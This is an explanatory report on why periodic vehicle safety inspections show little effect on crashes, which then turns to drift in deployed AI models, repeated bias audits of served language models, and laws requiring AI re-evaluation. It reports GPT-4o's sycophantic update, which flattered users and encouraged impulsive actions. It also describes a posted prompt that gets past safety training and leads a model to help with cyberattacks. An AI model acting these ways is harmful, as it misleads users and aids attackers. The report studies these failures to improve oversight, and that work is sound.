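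Garages may be less lenient about safety than about emissions, because drivers gain almost nothing personally from a cleaner exhaust, but most want to know if their brakes are about to fail. But a safety inspection relies more on the mechanic's judgement than California's emissions test, much of which is controlled by the testing machine. Poitras and Sutter also cite evidence from Hemenway (1989) that drivers look for garages that barely inspect the car.

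If inspectors find only half of the defects, inspections are less effective but still prevent some crashes. In the earlier model with *k* = 2, annual inspections would remove 23% of defective time instead of 43%. If defects would cause 3% of crashes without inspections, the inspections would then prevent 0.7% of crashes instead of 1.3%.

Governments can reduce this problem by changing who chooses and pays the inspector. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this in Gujarat, India (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, much as drivers choose a garage. The auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true levels were usually higher.

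The researchers randomly assigned 233 of the experiment's 473 factories to a new system, where each factory had to use a randomly chosen auditor. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, and an independent agency re-measured a random sample of their readings. In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy, according to 3ie, which publishes evaluations of development programmes.

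Auditors in the new system reported more truthfully and passed far fewer factories that should have failed. The better inspections also led factories to pollute less. The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell whether random assignment, the payment method or the extra checks mattered most.

The same reforms would probably help less with cars, because an honest brake inspection can prevent only the crashes that bad brakes would have caused. A pollution auditor measures the harm itself, so a factory can pass an honest audit only by reducing its pollution.

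### Do drivers take more risks in a safer car?

In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers respond to safety regulations by driving less carefully. Researchers who find that inspections do not reduce crashes often suggest this response, called risk compensation, as a reason. Merrell and colleagues suggested it after finding no effect on deaths, and Christensen and Elvik suggested it too. Neither study measured how people drove. Crash rates would also have stayed the same if inspectors had missed every defect, so a lack of effect is not evidence of risk compensation.

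Poitras and Sutter designed their study partly to test for risk compensation. They reasoned that if inspections removed old cars from the road but did not reduce casualties, drivers must be cancelling out the benefit. If the old cars stayed, the inspections probably weren't causing extra repairs. They found that the old cars stayed on the road, which counts against risk compensation.

By the same reasoning, the newer estimate that repeal increased the fleet by 3–4% would support it. But this reasoning leaves out the possibility that inspections improve cars without changing how people drive, and still prevent too few crashes to detect.

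If repairs prevented 1.3% of crashes, a similarly small increase in risky driving would cancel out the benefit. No study of inspections could rule out an increase that small.

However, most drivers can compensate only for defects they know about. Someone who hasn't noticed a dead brake light has no reason to drive more carefully before the repair or less carefully after it. Inspections should help most with faults that owners haven't noticed, so changes in driving probably don't cancel out much of the benefit.

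Passing an inspection could also make drivers overconfident, even if their car had no defects. If so, crashes should be more common just after an inspection. The Danish study found no sign of this. If anything, its cars had slightly fewer crashes in the first 90 days.

### Why do trucks crash more after an inspection?

American trucks seem to crash more after inspections. Liang (2023), in *Do Safety Inspections Improve Safety*, used the records of 23 million trucks that inspectors checked between 1996 and 2018. Nearly all trucks must enter a highway weigh station when it is open, and inspectors choose some for a full inspection. They check the driver's working hours and fitness to drive, and the truck's brakes, tyres and cargo. Liang compared each truck's crash rate in the 14 days before a weigh-station inspection with its rate in the 14 days starting from the inspection.

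After an inspection, there were 2.84 more crashes per 100,000 trucks per day than before. This increase is 44.6% of the average crash rate over the whole four weeks, or about 57% of the pre-inspection rate. It excludes the 20% of inspections that found problems serious enough that the truck or driver had to stop immediately. Including them gives an increase of 43.5%.

Liang's explanation is that drivers become less careful after an inspection because they don't expect another one soon. Inspectors usually pay less attention to trucks that have recently passed, and some of those trucks get a decal that generally exempts them from further inspection for three months. Their drivers may then speed, work longer hours or check the truck less carefully before setting off.

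Several findings support this explanation:

- Crashes involving only the truck rose by 74.9%, while crashes with other moving vehicles rose by 28.6%. The truck driver's behaviour is more likely to be responsible when no other vehicle is involved.
- In Texas, crashes that police blamed on the truck driver rose by about three-quarters. Crashes that were not due to the truck or its driver did not rise significantly.
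- The increase was smaller in states where trucks were more likely to have another inspection within three months.
- Liang estimates that crashes rose by 52% where the weekly inspection schedule was most predictable, but fell by 6% where it was least predictable.

The comparisons between states are weaker evidence than the others, because states with less predictable inspections may differ in other ways. The 6% fall also depends on an extreme value, more than five standard deviations from the average.

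It's also unclear whether a truck's chance of being inspected drops after an inspection. A truck has a 1.3% chance of another inspection within a week, 8.9% within 13 weeks and 19.9% within a year. Liang compares the 1.3% with a chance of more than 15% before an inspection, but the 15% covers about six months. Another inspection is most likely soon after the last one, with a 1.3% chance in the first week and an average of only about 0.3% a week after week 13, over the rest of the year. Trucks that inspectors stop very often could be creating this pattern, so an individual truck's chance might still fall after an inspection.

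A more serious problem is the bias that Keall and colleagues pointed out in the Norwegian car study. A truck wrecked on Monday won't reach a weigh station on Thursday, so its crash is missing from the count of crashes before inspections, while a crash three days after an inspection is counted.

This bias could be large. Liang's main data include a crash only if someone died, someone needed immediate medical treatment away from the scene, or a vehicle needed towing. If just over a third of these crashes kept the truck off the road for at least two weeks, that would explain the whole increase. The bias could also explain why the increase was larger for single-vehicle crashes, which include rollovers, and larger still for fatal crashes. There were about 15 fatal crashes in each two-day period before inspections and 52 in each one after.

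Liang tried to address the problem by excluding more serious crashes, and found a similar increase of 45.6%. But crashes without injuries are in the data only if a vehicle needed towing, so many of the remaining trucks may also have been out of action. In another test, Liang moved the inspections to random dates and the increase disappeared. This doesn't rule out the bias either, because a random date can fall while a truck is being repaired, when a real inspection could not happen.

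The Texas data are better evidence against this bias. A wrecked truck is off the road whoever caused the crash, so the bias should affect all types of crash. Crashes not due to the truck or its driver did not rise significantly, though Texas had only 756 crashes in the four-week periods and the result was close to significant (*p* = 0.063). The increase may be partly real, but 44.6% is probably too high.

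Liang deals with some other explanations more convincingly. The increase was almost the same in firms with one truck and one driver, so it isn't due to firms changing drivers after an inspection. Inspections happened on slightly drier days than usual, so bad weather is an unlikely cause. The increase lasted at least two weeks and was similar after short and long inspections, so speeding to make up for lost time probably doesn't explain it. Liang can't tell whether drivers worried less about another inspection or felt that their truck was safer, and only the second would be risk compensation.

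Over a full year, the effect is much smaller than 44.6%. Liang estimates about one extra crash for every 1,000 inspections, or roughly 5% more than a truck would normally have in a year. Nationally, this comes to 1,803 extra crashes a year, at a cost of $1.6 billion.

These figures compare drivers after an inspection with the same drivers before it, when the possibility of an inspection may already have been making them more careful. They therefore do not mean that the inspection programme causes 1,803 more crashes than having no programme would. Liang doesn't recommend ending the programme. A National Academies report cites a federal estimate that roadside inspections prevented 12,667 truck crashes in 2003, although that figure comes from a model rather than a direct comparison of crash rates.

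Predictable inspections can also encourage people to prepare for them. Andrew Balthrop and Alex Scott analysed nearly 10 million truck inspections to see how firms responded to campaigns announced in advance. The Canadian Trucking Alliance's *Announced Truck Inspection Campaigns Make Lasting Gains* reports that large firms followed the rules better before the campaigns and for weeks afterwards. Some small firms avoided the inspections instead. The trade news site FreightWaves reports that about 5% fewer one-person trucking companies operate during the main campaign week.

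The truck results may not apply to cars. Roadside inspectors can penalise truck drivers for breaking rules on working hours or alcohol, so they have a reason to behave better when an inspection seems likely. A car inspection checks only the car. The owner might put off replacing the tyres until the next test, but has no reason to drive faster just because that test is a year away.

### Random inspections of workplaces

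Inspections have reduced harm in some workplaces. California's workplace-safety regulator randomly chose workplaces in high-risk industries to inspect. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared them with similar workplaces that the regulator could have chosen but didn't, and found about 9% fewer injuries in the inspected workplaces. Because the choice was random, the difference is unlikely to be due to more careful employers getting inspected.

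This is much better evidence of a benefit than any study of car inspections provides. But it doesn't show that random inspections work better than periodic ones, because the study didn't compare the two. The workplace inspections may have succeeded for reasons other than being random. Government inspectors don't lose customers when they report a problem, and the share of workplace injuries caused by unsafe conditions is probably larger than the share of crashes caused by car defects.

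### Which explanations have the best evidence?

One explanation is that defects cause only a small share of crashes. The best-supported other explanation is that inspectors miss or ignore defects. The random checks in New Jersey and California both suggest that regular inspections fail to deal with about half of faulty cars. The main doubt is whether garages are as lenient about brakes as about emissions.

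Owners would have made some of the repairs that inspections prompt anyway, which must reduce the benefit of inspections to some extent. But nobody has measured how quickly owners fix defects without an inspection, and the evidence on scrapping is mixed.

There is less evidence that predictable timing matters. The truck study is very large, but bias in the data may explain part of its main result, and car crashes don't rise in the same way after an inspection. Risk compensation has the weakest support, because most researchers who suggest it had no direct evidence of how people drove.

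The better-supported explanations are enough to account for the missing effect on crashes. Suppose defects would cause 3% of crashes without inspections, inspectors find half of the defects, and owners fix defects on their own within about three months (*k* = 4). In the earlier model, annual inspections would prevent only about 0.4% of crashes, too few for any of the studies so far to detect.

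## How do deployed AI models degrade or change?

A model's parameters normally stay fixed after deployment, but its results can still get worse when its surroundings change. This is called drift, a change over time in a deployed model's inputs, its behaviour, or the relationship it learned to predict.

Some systems, however, keep learning in use. *AI Impermanence* (Brecker, Lins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Netflix's recommender, which adapts to viewers' preferences. Based on interviews with 26 experts, the paper concludes that AI systems can change by accident, through updates or by design.

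### What can change

A model's inputs can change even if the right answer for each input stays the same. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a model trained on elderly patients that then has to assess younger ones. An illness can also become more or less common. If 10% of patients had sepsis in the hospital where a model was trained, its risk estimates may be too low in a hospital where 20% do.

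Some changes in inputs are harmless. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical website with a model that predicts which customers will leave. Visits by younger users suddenly drop. The cause might be an advertising campaign aimed at older shoppers, in which case the engineers can wait. It might be a rival's sale that has actually changed how younger users behave, in which case the model needs retraining. Or the software that records visits could be broken. The engineers can't tell which of these has happened from the input data alone.

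The relation between inputs and outcomes can change too, which researchers call concept drift. For instance, under new clinical guidelines, the same test results may lead to a different diagnosis than they would have last year. This is harder to detect because the inputs can look normal. The operator has to compare predictions with actual outcomes, which may take months to arrive.

The provider of a served model can also change it without its customers doing anything. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) uses "version drift" for cases where the provider keeps the model but changes how it runs, for example by adding a safety filter. It uses "product drift" for cases where the provider withdraws the model or puts a different one behind the same name.

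Users find new uses for a model after its release. OpenAI said in 2025 that people were relying on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, point out that people's prompts and expectations keep changing as they gain experience with a model. Tests written before release then cover less and less of what people do with the model.

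Finally, outsiders can discover capabilities in a model that its developer didn't know about, including harmful ones. Suppose someone posts a prompt online that gets past a model's safety training. The model may then help anyone who copies the prompt to carry out a cyberattack, even if it refused the day before. If people can download the model's parameters, they can also train it further on their own computers, where the developer can't see or stop them.

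| What changes | Gradual or sudden? | Who can see it? | Would users notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Either | Whoever runs the system, if they record the inputs | Only if the results become obviously bad |
| Relation between inputs and outcomes | Either | Whoever collects the true outcomes, often after a delay | Often not until the outcomes are known |
| Served model or the software around it | Usually sudden | The provider, and customers if it tells them | Often, if answers get much worse, but not if only an average shifts |
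| Uses | Mostly gradual | The provider, from its records of use | They know what they are doing, but not whether anyone has tested it |
| Outsiders' methods | Slow to develop, sudden once published | At first only the people who found them | Ordinary users would not |

### Groceries and house prices

Instacart, an online grocery service, used a machine-learning model to deal with out-of-stock products. When shopping habits changed suddenly in March 2020 because of COVID-19, the model's accuracy fell from 93% to 61%, according to Brecker and colleagues.

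An earlier assessment had found the predictions of Instacart's model reliable. If Instacart had tested it every January, the model would have passed in 2020 and then made several times as many errors for ten months before the next test. Instacart had to change how it trained the model, but Brecker and colleagues think the company noticed the problem too late.

The property company Zillow had a slower and more expensive failure. It bought houses at prices based on a model's estimates and did not adjust the model when the market changed. The model overvalued the houses, and Zillow lost $304 million and closed the buying scheme in November 2021. Zillow presumably could not be sure it had overpaid for a house until it tried to resell it, which would have delayed the warning.

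These are well-known failures, so they show how bad drift can get rather than how bad it usually is.

### Clinical models

Medicine has better measurements, and the changes are usually smaller. Researchers often report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model rates a random patient who had the outcome as higher risk than a random patient who did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

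Models predicting deaths in Hong Kong's intensive care units performed only slightly worse when their training data was older. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* compared models trained on patients from each year between 2008 and 2017, all tested on patients from 2018. The model trained on 2017 data scored 0.878 at predicting deaths and the one trained on 2008 data scored 0.852, an average loss of about 0.003 for each year older the data was. The best score, 0.881, came from the 2013 data, so newer data did not always help.

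Guan and colleagues found a similarly slow decline in four models that predicted deaths in hospital in Maryland. Using 1.83 million patient records, they found the models could remain effective for more than a year after training, but gradually got worse. A study of heart surgery in Britain also found strong evidence that model performance declined between 2012 and 2019.

*Development and Validation of a Machine Learning-Based Prediction Model for Illness Uncertainty* reports a larger drop in a model that predicts how uncertain cancer patients feel about their illness. The model scored 0.763 on its training patients, 0.724 on other patients from the same period, and 0.663 on later patients at the same centre. The relevant drop is from 0.724 to 0.663, because almost any model does best on its own training data.

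A model can also keep ranking patients well while its probabilities become wrong, which is called calibration drift. For example, 30% of the patients it gives a 20% risk might now have the outcome. Guan and colleagues report that researchers found this pattern when they followed seven models of acute kidney injury for nine years.

It also appears in *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients*. The model ranked 152 later patients well, with an AUC of 0.88, but its risk estimates were too high on average and too extreme. Neither the patients' characteristics nor the frequency of severe thirst had changed significantly, so a monitor that tracked only the inputs would probably have missed the problem. Drift may not be the whole explanation, because an overfitted model also gives extreme probabilities for new patients, even those seen soon after training.

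Bad calibration matters more for some uses than for others. *Validation, Calibration and Transparency, More than Accuracy* explains in its review of AI for antibiotic resistance that doctors could still use a badly calibrated model to decide which patients to review first, but could not safely use it to treat everyone with a predicted risk above 30%.

Many of these studies are too small to measure drift precisely. In *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model for early prediction*, a model of irregular heartbeat after heart surgery scored 0.740 on later patients, only 0.029 lower than before. But only 184 patients were in this later group, and about a fifth of them had the condition, so the true fall could have been several times larger, or zero. *Incremental Predictive Value of Post-Baseline Surgery and the Impact of Temporal Coding* used data from 2008–2017 to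 predict deaths from a heart infection in 2018–2026. The model predicted that 27.3% of patients would die within 180 days, and 34.7% did. The 95% confidence interval for this gap runs from −2.4 to 18.8 percentage points, so the gap may be due to chance.

Most of this evidence also comes from testing models on old records. In the review of antibiotic resistance, only one study measured drift prospectively, and it found some.

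When clinical drift is this slow, a yearly test could catch it before it became serious, if the hospital checked calibration as well as ranking. It would help much less with a sudden change like Instacart's.

### Did GPT-4 get worse in 2023?

Served models can change much faster. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked OpenAI's GPT-4 the same questions in March and June 2023 and found large differences in how it handled mathematics, sensitive questions and code. In the first version of their paper, they reported that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%.

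The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in that test was prime. The March model called nearly every number prime, whether or not it was, and the June model called nearly every number composite. GPT-4 had changed its default answer, but it had not lost an ability. The code test had a similar flaw. It counted an answer as a failure if the code did not run exactly as written, and the June model had started to put formatting marks around its code.

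The comparison is therefore good evidence that GPT-4's behaviour changed within three months, but poor evidence that the model became less capable. According to Facchini, OpenAI never disclosed when or how it had updated the model. A customer whose software directly ran code generated by GPT-4 would have had a problem, even if the code was just as good.

Guan and colleagues cite another test, in which GPT-4 changed 25.5% of its answers to a radiology exam when researchers repeated the questions several months later. Some of those changes may be random, since a language model can give different answers to the same question. Repeating the exam on the same day would have shown how many were random.

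### Faults that developers introduced after release

Developers have since published detailed accounts of their own mistakes. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

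OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The company noticed the problem within days and began to restore the old version on 28 April.

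None of the tests that OpenAI required before release measured sycophancy, so repeating them, even daily, would not have found the fault. In the terms used earlier for car inspections, the tests' detection rate for this fault was close to zero.

Three overlapping faults degraded the responses of Anthropic's Claude models in August and September 2025. Anthropic sent some requests to the wrong servers, misconfigured some servers so that they produced corrupted text, and was affected by a bug in the software that prepares models for Google's chips. The first fault affected 16% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on 31 August, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Each fault had different symptoms on different machines, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause. Users' reports helped the company find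 the bugs, according to Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025). Anthropic admitted that it had taken too long to notice them itself, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*.

Anthropic had similar trouble in spring 2026 with Claude Code, its programming tool. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to the tool. In March, the company reduced how long the models reasoned by default, because some users had complained of delays. Later that month, it tried to delete old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour, but a bug repeated the deletion at every turn, so Claude kept losing its record of why it had done things. In April, the company told the models to keep their final answers under 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of testing had found no harm from this instruction, but a broader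 set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation.

Users noticed before Anthropic understood what was wrong. Fortune (2026) reported that some cancelled their subscriptions and that an executive at the chipmaker AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic's internal tests did not reproduce the problems at first. The faults did not affect customers who used the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface (API), so an auditor who tested the models that way would have missed them.

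The table lists the dates of five of these faults and the chance that a yearly test on a random day would have taken place during each one.

| Fault | Dates | Chance that a yearly test falls within them |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy in GPT-4o | 24–29 April 2025 | 1% |
| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August–4 September 2025 | 8% |
| Shorter default reasoning in Claude Code | 4 March–7 April 2026 | 9% |
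| Repeated deletion of reasoning in Claude Code | 26 March–10 April 2026 | 4% |
| Word limits in Claude Code | 16–20 April 2026 | 1% |

Yearly tests would have missed nearly all of these faults, even if the tests could detect them. But the list is biased towards short-lived faults, which developers fixed quickly because users noticed the obvious effects and complained. A fault that nobody can see in a single answer might last much longer, and Facchini's study concerns a fault of this kind.

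### A bias audit repeated after a year

If a model gives one startup founder €120,000 and another €105,000, neither founder can tell whether the model is biased. An auditor can find out by sending it thousands of applications that are identical except for the founder's name and university. Researchers have long tested employers for discrimination in the same way, by sending them matching CVs under different names.

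Facchini ran this kind of audit on served models, asking each one whether to invest in a startup and how much. The founders' 36 names signalled two genders and six origins. Half of the profiles named an elite university (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) and the other half named a less prestigious one in the same country. Each model judged each of the 216 profiles 25 times, for 5,400 calls per run.

The first audit, on 14 September 2025, covered four models. Facchini repeated it exactly a year later, with newer models added, and again five weeks after that, when each model judged six different startups. The study used 248,400 calls over 13 months.

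Of the original four models, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was available for the second audit in the same way as before, under the same name. Google had shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Mistral had retired Mistral Large 2411. Together AI, which hosts other developers' models, had withdrawn DeepSeek-V3.1 from the service Facchini had used.

GPT-4.1 favoured founders from elite universities both times, but by less in 2026. The average gap fell from €16,950 to €12,966. Facchini mainly reports the gap in standard deviations of the amounts, and by that measure it fell from 0.47 to 0.37. The 0.30 advantage that French names had over white American ones the year before also disappeared. The prompts were identical, character for character, so a change in wording can't explain these differences.

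There is fairly good evidence that GPT-4.1 changed, but weaker evidence for any particular change. The fall in the elite advantage is statistically significant after correction for testing nine effects if every response counts as independent (*p* = 0.029), but not if the 36 names count as a sample of all the names Facchini could have used (*p* = 0.585). The nine effects taken together did change significantly by this stricter standard (*p* = 0.005), though such tests can give *p*-values that are too low with only a few dozen names.

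In the third audit, five weeks after the second, GPT-4.1's elite advantage was 0.38, almost the same as before. This suggests that the model's results vary little over short periods, which makes it more likely that the fall over the previous year was real.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was much less stable. Its elite advantage rose from about €37,000 to about €71,000 in the same five weeks, though its name did not change. GPT-4.1 changed far less in a year. Facchini had repeated the test only once for each model, so could not say whether the rise was real or noise. If some models change this much from one month to the next, a single yearly audit could be badly misleading even on the day of the test.

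Facchini also can't say why GPT-4.1 changed. OpenAI might have altered how it ran the model or served a different model under the same name. The 2025 responses did not record which model had answered, and OpenAI's billing history no longer went back that far, so the only evidence that the responses came from GPT-4.1 is the code that requested them.

### Do audit results carry over to the next model?

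When a provider retires a model, customers usually switch to its successor, and some may assume that the old audit still applies. The table shows the average extra investment for founders from elite universities, counting a refusal as zero.

| Provider | Older model | Successor, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1: €12,966 (2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol: €24,987 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: €32,141 (2025) | Gemini 3.7 Flash: €21,051 |
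| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.1: €31,421 (2025) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro: €75,055 |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 2411: €24,084 (2025) | Mistral Large 2512: €19,691 |

The overall pattern of biases differed significantly between the older model and its successor in all four pairs. The change in the elite advantage was significant only for DeepSeek after correction for all 36 comparisons. In every pair except OpenAI's, the effect of the new model can't be separated from the effect of a year passing.

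The bias took a different form in DeepSeek's successor. Among founders who got money, the funding gap between elite and other founders shrank from €30,435 to €9,403. But the gap in how often the model agreed to invest grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. An auditor who looked only at the amounts would have concluded that the bias had mostly gone.

The direction of the bias was much more stable than its size. All sixteen runs that used the original startup favoured elite founders, and so did 35 of the 36 combinations of model and startup in the third audit. Three of the 36 results, all from GPT-5.6 Sol, were not statistically significant. Facchini argues that the whole class of models shares this bias, perhaps because they learn from similar data, but that a measurement of its exact size holds only for one model on one date. A general warning that models favour founders from elite universities,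 based on an audit of many models, could therefore stay valid for longer than a precise figure from an audit of one. Facchini does not claim that favouring elite founders is unfair.

### How much warning providers give

Facchini also read the public documents of the five developers and Together AI. None of their contracts guaranteed that a model would stay the same. The notice they promised before retiring a generally available model ranged from none to six months.

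| Company | Notice promised | Notice given in this study |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months | Three months for GPT-4.1 |
| Mistral | Six months | Three months for Mistral Large 2411 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Model not retired |
| Together AI | Two to three weeks | Only the removal date is known for DeepSeek-V3.1 |
| Google | None stated | Three and a half months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |

OpenAI and Mistral each gave half the notice they had promised. OpenAI's policy allows a shorter period for safety or legal reasons, but the company gave no reason. It announced GPT-4.1's retirement a month after the second audit, with a shutdown date of 14 January 2027. New York City accepts audits of hiring tools for up to a year, so a customer relying on one could have to replace the model halfway through that period.

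Retirement notices also don't cover smaller changes. OpenAI says in its documentation that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can affect a model's answers. Anthropic promises that its fixed versions will stay the same, but the promise excludes infrastructure, safety filters and default settings. Google began routing requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash on 8 October 2026, and announced this in its changelog rather than in the model's responses.

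### Would re-audits after each change work better?

Facchini recommends auditing a model when it changes instead of at a fixed interval. A retirement notice, a redirect to another model or a changed version identifier would trigger a new audit. Providers would have to announce changes and state in every response which model produced it. Customers would use fixed versions where they could, record the exact prompts, and check decisions as well as amounts.

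These change-triggered checks would work for the retirements and Google's redirect, which all had dates. They would not have caught the change in GPT-4.1, because OpenAI announced nothing to trigger a check. Facchini found that change by repeating an audit on a date chosen in advance, which is periodic inspection. Even requiring every response to name its model might not help, since responses from Claude Fable 5.1 carried the same model name before and after its bias nearly doubled.

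Facchini therefore also wants customers to test served models continuously. This looks practical for an automated audit. One of the Claude runs completed all 5,400 calls in a little over an hour, so a company could repeat it every week. Weekly runs would also show how much each model normally varies, which two or three audits cannot show.

The study covers one invented task, and Facchini admits several other limits. The theory that the bias persists while the evidence expires came after the first two audits, so those results can't independently test it. Nobody checked whether people would associate the names with the intended gender and origin. One person classified the providers' documents with help from a language model. Large customers may also have private contracts with better terms. The argument doesn't apply to organisations that run a downloaded model on their own computers, since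 they decide when it changes.

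## What re-evaluation do AI rules require, and what has it achieved?

Lawmakers have more often required checks on a fixed schedule, usually once a year, than the change-triggered audits that Facchini recommends. The table groups the main rules by what triggers a check and gives their status in December 2026.

| What sets off a check | Rule | What someone must check | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | New York City's Local Law 144 | How a hiring tool's results differ by sex and race, every year | In force since July 2023 |
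| Calendar | Illinois's SB 315 | Whether a large AI developer follows its own safety framework, every year | Takes effect January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| Calendar | California's SB 53 | The developer's safety framework, every year | In force since January 2026 |
| Calendar | New York State's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Calendar, unless nothing has changed | EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | The risks of a developer's most capable models, every six months | Voluntary; published July 2025 |
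| Change | EU AI Act, on reassessment | Whether a modified high-risk system still meets the Act's requirements | Agreed start dates December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Change | US plans for updating medical AI | Whether an update stays within a plan approved in advance | In use |
| Monitoring | EU AI Act, on monitoring | How a high-risk system performs in use | Same as for reassessment |
| All three | US bank supervisors' 2011 guidance | Whether each of a bank's models still works as intended | Replaced in April 2026 |

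### Auditing a developer or testing its model

New York City's law bars employers from using certain software to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often the software favours people of each sex and race, and the employer posts a summary online.

Illinois's law applies mainly to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. From 2028, each developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. The developer must review this framework at least once a year and hire an independent auditor every year.

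Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor reports whether the developer has complied with the rules on frameworks and disclosure, and assesses its internal controls. The auditor doesn't have to test a model, so DLA Piper's (2026) description of these as audits of AI models is misleading. A similar law for cars would require an inspector to check the manufacturer's safety procedures each year, but not to examine any cars.

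Checking whether developers follow their own procedures can still be useful. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a shift from transparency to verification, and until now outsiders have mostly had to trust developers' own documents. If a framework calls for tests every six months, the auditor should find out whether the developer ran them. But developers write their own frameworks, and Illinois can seek up to $1 million the first time a developer fails to follow its framework, which gives developers a reason to promise less.

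The law deals with only some of the auditor's incentives. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did when their auditors misreported pollution.

Large developers must also send Illinois a summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risks from using their models internally, but they don't have to make a new assessment each time. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025), a bill from Representative Daniel Didech, would have made developers publish a risk assessment at least every 90 days. Didech later became the chief House sponsor of SB 315, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, and the House passed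 that weaker bill by 110 votes to none.

California's SB 53 also makes large developers review their frameworks every year, though a developer could complete such a review without running any new tests. DLA Piper finds the California, New York and Illinois laws very similar apart from Illinois's audits. These audits have "no analog in California or New York law", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

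The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to periodic inspection of a model. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to send the EU's AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip an update if the model's capabilities, behaviour and permitted uses haven't changed, or if they will release a more capable model within a month. They must report sooner if they have reason to think their earlier conclusions no longer hold. This schedule makes more sense than a fixed date alone, but it relies on the company to notice changes.

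Some developers have set their own intervals. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to test for dangerous capabilities every three months and after each fourfold increase in effective computing power. The 2024 version extended the three-month interval to six. Anthropic gave a reasonable argument for using calendar time, which was that it had no better measure of how much people's methods for getting more out of a model had improved.

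Six American companies have also promised to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as part of a voluntary accord they signed with President Trump in September. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month after the hiring deadline, so the auditors may start work before they know what to audit against.

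### Checks after a change

The EU AI Act requires a new assessment when someone makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants or controls part of a medical device. A change counts as substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects whether the system meets the Act's requirements. A change to the system's intended purpose counts too. If a system keeps learning in use, changes its provider described in advance don't require a new assessment.

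This rule covers changes to the system but not changes in the world around it. If a high-risk system failed the way Instacart's did, without anyone modifying the model, the rule would not require a new assessment.

The Act does set one time limit for high-risk systems. Certificates from outside assessment bodies expire after four or five years at most, and the provider needs a reassessment to extend them. But providers can assess most high-risk systems themselves, including hiring tools, and the limit doesn't apply to those systems because they have no certificate.

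There is no record yet of how well any of this works. Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them until December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Systems already on the market when the rules begin will be exempt unless someone significantly changes their design (Zanon Diaz, Brennan and Corcoran, 2025, *Navigating the EU AI Act*). A provider could therefore avoid the rules by leaving an old model unchanged, even if the model needs retraining.

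Stricter rules about changes already apply in factories that make medical devices. Manufacturers there must validate any software that affects product quality before they use it, and validate it again after every change. Zanon Diaz and colleagues describe a common way to decide how many samples a validation needs. If the software must catch at least a fraction *R* of defects, and the manufacturer wants confidence *C* in that conclusion, the number of defective samples it must catch without missing one is

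*n* = ln(1 − *C*)/ln(*R*).

For high-risk inspections, typical values are *C* = 95% and *R* = 99%, which gives 299 samples. This is a demanding test, and real defects can be so rare that manufacturers have to make artificial ones. A manufacturer that retrained its model every month would have to repeat the test each time. Zanon Diaz and colleagues consider only models that stay fixed after deployment, because current practice makes other kinds hard to use. If each change requires an expensive check, companies will make fewer changes, and some of the changes they skip would have made the system safer.

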